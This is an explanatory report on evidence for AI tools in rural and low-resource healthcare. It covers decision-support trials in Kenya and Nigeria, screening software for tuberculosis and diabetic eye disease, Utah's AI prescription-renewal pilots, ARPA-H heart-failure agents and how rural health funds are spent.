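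*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the officers the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

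A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda officers for 14 days. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted, in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of the others. But the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups, and one supplied 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

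The trial therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of its researchers, estimated that detecting a benefit would take about 139,000 patients, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so it could in principle reach that number in under five months.

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but better advice would help only if officers acted on it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92 percent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in fewer than one in five cases, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

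Officers also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* examined 1,469 records from 2024, when the Kenyan clinics were using an earlier version of the tool. The tool had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations entered the officer's final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a follow-up review found no patient who came to harm as a result. Still, the officers stopped only 42 percent of the harmful advice, a rate closer to the exhausted nurse's in the event tree than to the rested nurse's.

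### What doctors saw when they examined the same patients

The Kenyan error ratings came from people reading notes, which would omit any symptom the officer missed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). In each of 660 visits in early 2025, a community health worker with a three-year diploma drafted a care plan, a language model commented on it, and the worker revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

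The physicians found errors in 64 percent of the original plans. The workers changed their prescriptions in 54 percent of visits, and in 95 percent they said the tool had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little or no improvement. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38 to 36 percent, and missed diagnoses did not change. When other doctors read only the notes for 59 of the patients, they clearly preferred the revised plans. Ratings based on notes may therefore make such tools look more useful than they are. However, these doctors had more training and may have noticed long-term risks that the physicians at the clinic gave less weight.

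The workers were poor at telling the model's good advice from its bad advice. They followed a third of its suggestions, and 58 percent of those would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with about 53 percent of all its suggestions. A service that relies on health workers to filter out bad advice should test whether they can.

A stronger model would probably make better suggestions, but they would still depend on what the worker asked and noticed. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's own description of each patient, its suggestions on laboratory tests improved, but it still gave more than one piece of advice per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

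*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in simulated consultations on 150 invented cases in Polish. Such tests can show whether a model reaches the right diagnosis from a conversation, but not whether a patient can afford to travel to a hospital afterwards. A trial more relevant to rural care is under way in China, where researchers registered a study of AI-assisted village doctors in August 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, 2026).

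### Treatment in the village

The clearest benefit to rural patients came from much simpler software. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in 103 villages in Lesotho, more than half of them over ten kilometres from a health facility or separated from it by a mountain or river. Lay workers, elected by their neighbours and trained by the government for six weeks, screened people at home for high blood pressure. In half of the villages they referred people with high readings to a health facility, and in the other half they prescribed tablets and adjusted the dose themselves, guided by an app that followed a set treatment algorithm.

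After a year, 58 percent of the people the lay workers treated had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48 percent of those they referred. Travel was probably the main reason for the gap. Among people who were not taking medicine at the start, 88 percent began treatment when the worker could provide it, and 37 percent did when they had to travel. Safety did not differ noticeably. A companion trial in diabetes, *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, also found that more people started treatment in the village, but it was too small to show whether their health improved.

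The app suited this job because one combination tablet and a few dose steps cover most patients. It could not have worked out why a child has a fever. A planner should still ask first whether a fixed protocol and a stock of drugs would be enough, since they are easier to test than a language model and work without a connection.

### X-rays and eye photographs

In tuberculosis screening, software scores each chest X-ray, and people whose X-rays score above a cut-off give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted such software in place of a human reader for screening people aged 15 and over. The WHO's target is for screening tests to detect at least 90 percent of people with the disease and clear at least 70 percent of those without it.

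The cut-off determines how many cases the programme misses and how many tests it must buy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people screened have tuberculosis. At the WHO target, the software finds 18 of them and also flags 294 healthy people, so the programme needs 312 sputum tests. If it can afford only 150, it must raise the cut-off and miss more cases.

A cut-off score that works in one place may not work in another. In a 2021 study, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues tested five commercial programs for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists, but only two met the WHO target. The programs did worse with older people and with people who had previously had tuberculosis, whose lungs may be scarred. A software update can also shift the scores, so last year's cut-off may lead to too many or too few referrals.

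A programme should therefore set its own cut-off by testing the sputum of everyone in a first group, whatever their score. The group has to be large. If 1,000 people include 20 with tuberculosis and the software finds 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, so rural districts should pool their results here too.

A 2014 review by Peter MacPherson and colleagues found that between 4 and 38 percent of people diagnosed with tuberculosis in poorer countries never started treatment. Fast results help people start sooner. In a later trial that MacPherson led at a clinic in Malawi, X-ray software combined with HIV testing cut the typical wait for tuberculosis treatment from 11 days to one.

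Diabetic eye disease also suits this kind of screening, because it can damage sight before the patient notices and laser treatment can prevent much of the blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that reads photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor. In its trial of 900 people at American primary care sites, it detected 87 percent of those with significant disease and cleared 91 percent of the rest. Google's program did better in ordinary Thai clinics. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that among 7,651 patients it detected 91.4 percent of those with sight-threatening disease and cleared 95.4 percent of the rest.

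Google's program had worked less well at first in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics and found that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs, often because the room was too bright or the picture was blurred. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. These image programs, like the tuberculosis ones, are specialised systems, not chatbots. Newer versions may read poor photographs better, but the clinic still needs a dark room and someone who can use the camera.

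### Whether eye screening pays off

The break-even reasoning applied earlier to pneumonia also shows how many patients must reach treatment for eye screening to be worthwhile. Suppose 80 of 1,000 people with diabetes have sight-threatening disease, and the program is as accurate as Google's was in Thailand. It finds 73 of the 80 and wrongly refers 42 healthy people. Treatment is worth 10 points, and a needless journey loses 1. One in ten of the people with the disease would have got treatment without screening, so the seven missed people each lose 1 point on average through false reassurance.

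In a trial in Rwanda, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues measured follow-up among 275 patients who needed a referral for their eyes. Of those who got the AI's result on the spot, 51.5 percent went to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6 percent of those who had to wait several days for a person to read the photographs. The table uses these rates and adds the Lesotho rate for comparison.

| Share of referred people who get treatment | Gain per 1,000 screened (points) | Gain if the program made no mistakes |
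|---|---|---|
| 11.6% (break-even) | 0 | 13 |
| 39.6% (Rwanda, result after several days) | 193 | 237 |
| 51.5% (Rwanda, result on the spot) | 275 | 332 |
| 88% (Lesotho, blood pressure tablets in the village) | 526 | 624 |

At the Rwandan rates, the programme is well worth having. Giving patients the result at once adds 82 points, while error-free software would add only 44 if patients still had to wait for the result. Lay workers cannot do laser treatment, but a van that brought a laser and an eye doctor to the district every few months might move follow-up towards the Lesotho rate, which would do far more good than better software.

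These gains assume that everyone who reaches the eye clinic gets treated. If only half do, the gain at the lower Rwandan rate drops from 193 points to about 34, counting the wasted journeys. If instead one person in five has to travel because their photograph is unreadable, the gain falls from 193 to 129. A planner should therefore visit the eye clinic and ask about its waiting list before buying the camera.

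### Prescriptions in Utah

Software that prescribes makes a decision that has until now required a licence. In January 2026 Utah began letting a program from Doctronic renew prescriptions. State and federal law do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

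An AI program in Utah can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and answer questions about their health, and the program either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

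In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that this check ends after 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. *Utah's Experiment* describes it as a check on the first 250 patients, which would be much weaker. Even under the stricter version, 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would show only that such mistakes happen less than about once in 83 renewals, by the rule of three.

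In May, the state published results from the program's first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, doctors would dispute about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended for every 1,000 requests, and those 65 would go through once the doctors' check ends. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

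A disputed renewal may be harmless, while a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is in danger. To judge the program, the state needs to know how many of the 65 disputed renewals would hurt someone and how many of the other 655 patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine. The second number may be close to zero in a town with a family doctor. It could be high in a county without one, although even there someone must have written the first prescription.

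Doctors object mainly to ending the review. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged Utah's medical licensing board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Other concerns are that the program could miss a drug interaction or a subtle sign of illness, and that people with addictions could learn which answers get them a drug. Doctors have a stake in who may prescribe, but a dispute rate of 9 percent gives them a reasonable case for continuing the review.

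Another weakness is that the program may lack important information about the patient. When the pilot began, the state did not require the program to have access to the patient's health record. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require this access, taking into account how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. A patient who feels well may not know that their last blood test showed failing kidneys, which makes some blood pressure drugs dangerous.

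Pharmacists provide a check on automated prescription renewals that many other uses of automation lack, but a county that has lost its pharmacy no longer has that check.

When the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, the AI policy office replied that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. But in October 2026 Utah added three pilots, one of which lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The others cover renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion and August as the other companies now taking part alongside Doctronic. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens,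 *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which partly answers the objection that Doctronic's own doctors had assessed its work.

Acne is a fairly low-risk place to start, but a first prescription is a new type of decision. It depends on the program's own diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on one that a clinician has already made.

### A heart specialist for counties without one

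Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. *ADVOCATE* describes a programme of the same name at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research. The programme will develop AI agents that patients can talk to at any hour and that can change their medicines, appointments, diet and exercise without a clinician's approval.

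In September 2026 ARPA-H chose its teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent for people with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the lungs. ARPA-H requires them to apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months, so patients in ordinary care are unlikely to use an authorised version before late 2028. The agency estimates that the agents, which do not exist yet, would save $28 billion a year.

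The programme includes several of the safeguards that a service without human backup needs. Updoc separates the part that talks from the part with medical authority, and every action must first pass a set of rules written by clinicians. Stanford University is building a second AI to supervise the agents. It will filter out unusual cases, check the rest against rules and investigate doubtful ones in depth. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents silently before testing them in randomised trials, and Duke University will test them at rural sites and in five health systems.

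ARPA-H describes the agents as members of a clinical team and expects them to pass difficult cases to people, which is a sound design where the team exists. A patient whose weight jumps by two kilograms in two days may need a higher dose of a water tablet, which an agent could arrange, but one who cannot breathe lying down may need a hospital that night. The agency should publish separate results for counties without a cardiologist, including how long patients waited after the agent asked for help. A trial at Kaiser, which has its own hospitals and specialists, cannot provide those results for a county that has neither.

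### Where the federal money goes

Most AI in American rural clinics over the next few years will be much less ambitious. The five-year, $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program pays for many things besides AI, and states plan to use the AI mainly for office work such as writing up visits, coding bills and requesting insurers' approval, according to KFF Health News. Washington State wants software that finds money its health system is owed.

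Some plans come closer to treating patients. Mississippi wants algorithms to guide ambulance crews on where to take patients and how to treat them, and New Hampshire wants to identify patients at high risk of bad reactions to drugs. Kentucky is considering chatbots that coach people on their health. Utah has said it is interested in using the fund for its prescription experiment.

KFF Health News found little evidence that any of this improves rural patients' health or access to care. A report it cites from ARISE, a group led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, calls health AI tools in general "poorly evaluated". The federal agency that runs the fund has no reporting rules specific to AI, though it is preparing a general form on states' progress. But Connecticut will track how often monitoring devices raise accurate alerts, and Texas will track cost savings.

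Limited evidence is less of a problem for note-taking than for treatment. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a small hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, said surveys there showed that note-taking software had reduced burnout. If the software fails, clinicians can type their own notes. If an ambulance algorithm sends a patient to the wrong hospital, the patient could die, so Mississippi should have to provide much more evidence before it relies on one.

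Mues also doubted that AI could save enough money to keep a struggling hospital open. About half of US rural hospitals lose money on their operations, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Clinics that are losing money can least afford a bad contract, and several states plan to use their share of the fund to help clinics choose and monitor tools.

### What rural patients say

KFF Health News interviewed six people in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a town of about 3,400 where more advanced care is at least an hour's drive away. They said the biggest problem was either cost or long waits caused by staff shortages. Most were still wary of AI as the answer. Tara Haffner worried about mistakes and wanted her care to stay between her and her doctor. Stephanie Keller, who wears a fitness watch, said of health chatbots, "I don't have the time to chat with AI every day."

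Doug Nikkila, who worried about neglect in understaffed nursing homes, suggested using AI to remind staff when a resident needs care and to alert them to falls. Staff would still provide the care. Mues said most patients at his clinic let clinicians use the note-taking software, although some were scared of AI.

Six people in one town do not represent rural America, and none of them had to choose between an AI and nothing. A county considering an automated service should ask its residents to make that choice, and tell them the real distances and waiting times. It should also ask those who would refuse the service what they would do instead, because if a third of patients avoid it, that third will be left with whatever existed before.

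### An emergency, a dead line and a closed hospital

Each of the four uses depends on things outside the clinic. The table shows what three common events would do to them.

| Use | Sudden emergency | Lost connection | Nearest hospital closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a clinician | The clinician acts alone, with whatever drugs and training are on site | The clinician carries on without advice | Advice to refer a patient means a longer journey, which fewer will make |
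| Image reading | A patient who is coughing up blood needs care, whatever the score | Photographs wait in a queue, and patients go home without a result | The programme finds disease that nobody nearby can treat |
| Prescription renewal | The program cannot examine someone with a bad reaction to a drug | Patients may run out of medicine | Patients may lose the laboratory that checks whether a drug is still safe |
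| Heart failure agent | A patient who cannot breathe needs an ambulance | Weight and blood pressure readings stop, and silence can look like good health | A warning reaches a team too far away to act on it |

The trials provide little evidence about emergencies. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, so their finding of no safety problem does not cover the cases in which a lone clinician most needs help. Planners need to prepare separately for emergencies, with oxygen, basic drugs and someone who has practised using them.

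A weak connection can do as much damage as no connection. When Penda gave AI Consult to half its officers, so many requests arrived together that answers came too late to use. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. At one of the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues observed, the internet went down for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of the expected 200. Many African community health workers have little or no electricity or signal where they work, according to Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026). A program for them has to run on the device itself, and its makers should test that version separately, because a model small enough for a phone is usually weaker.

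A hospital closure is the hardest of the three to notice because the software keeps working as before. Suppose a night line tells callers with mild chest discomfort to wait an hour and go to hospital if it gets worse. If the hospital is 40 minutes away, a caller whose discomfort turns out to be a heart attack arrives within two hours of the first call. If that hospital closes and the next is two hours away, the same caller arrives after three hours. No accuracy test would reveal this change. The clinic's approval should therefore name the hospital the line relies on and require the clinic to update the line's advice before that hospital closes.
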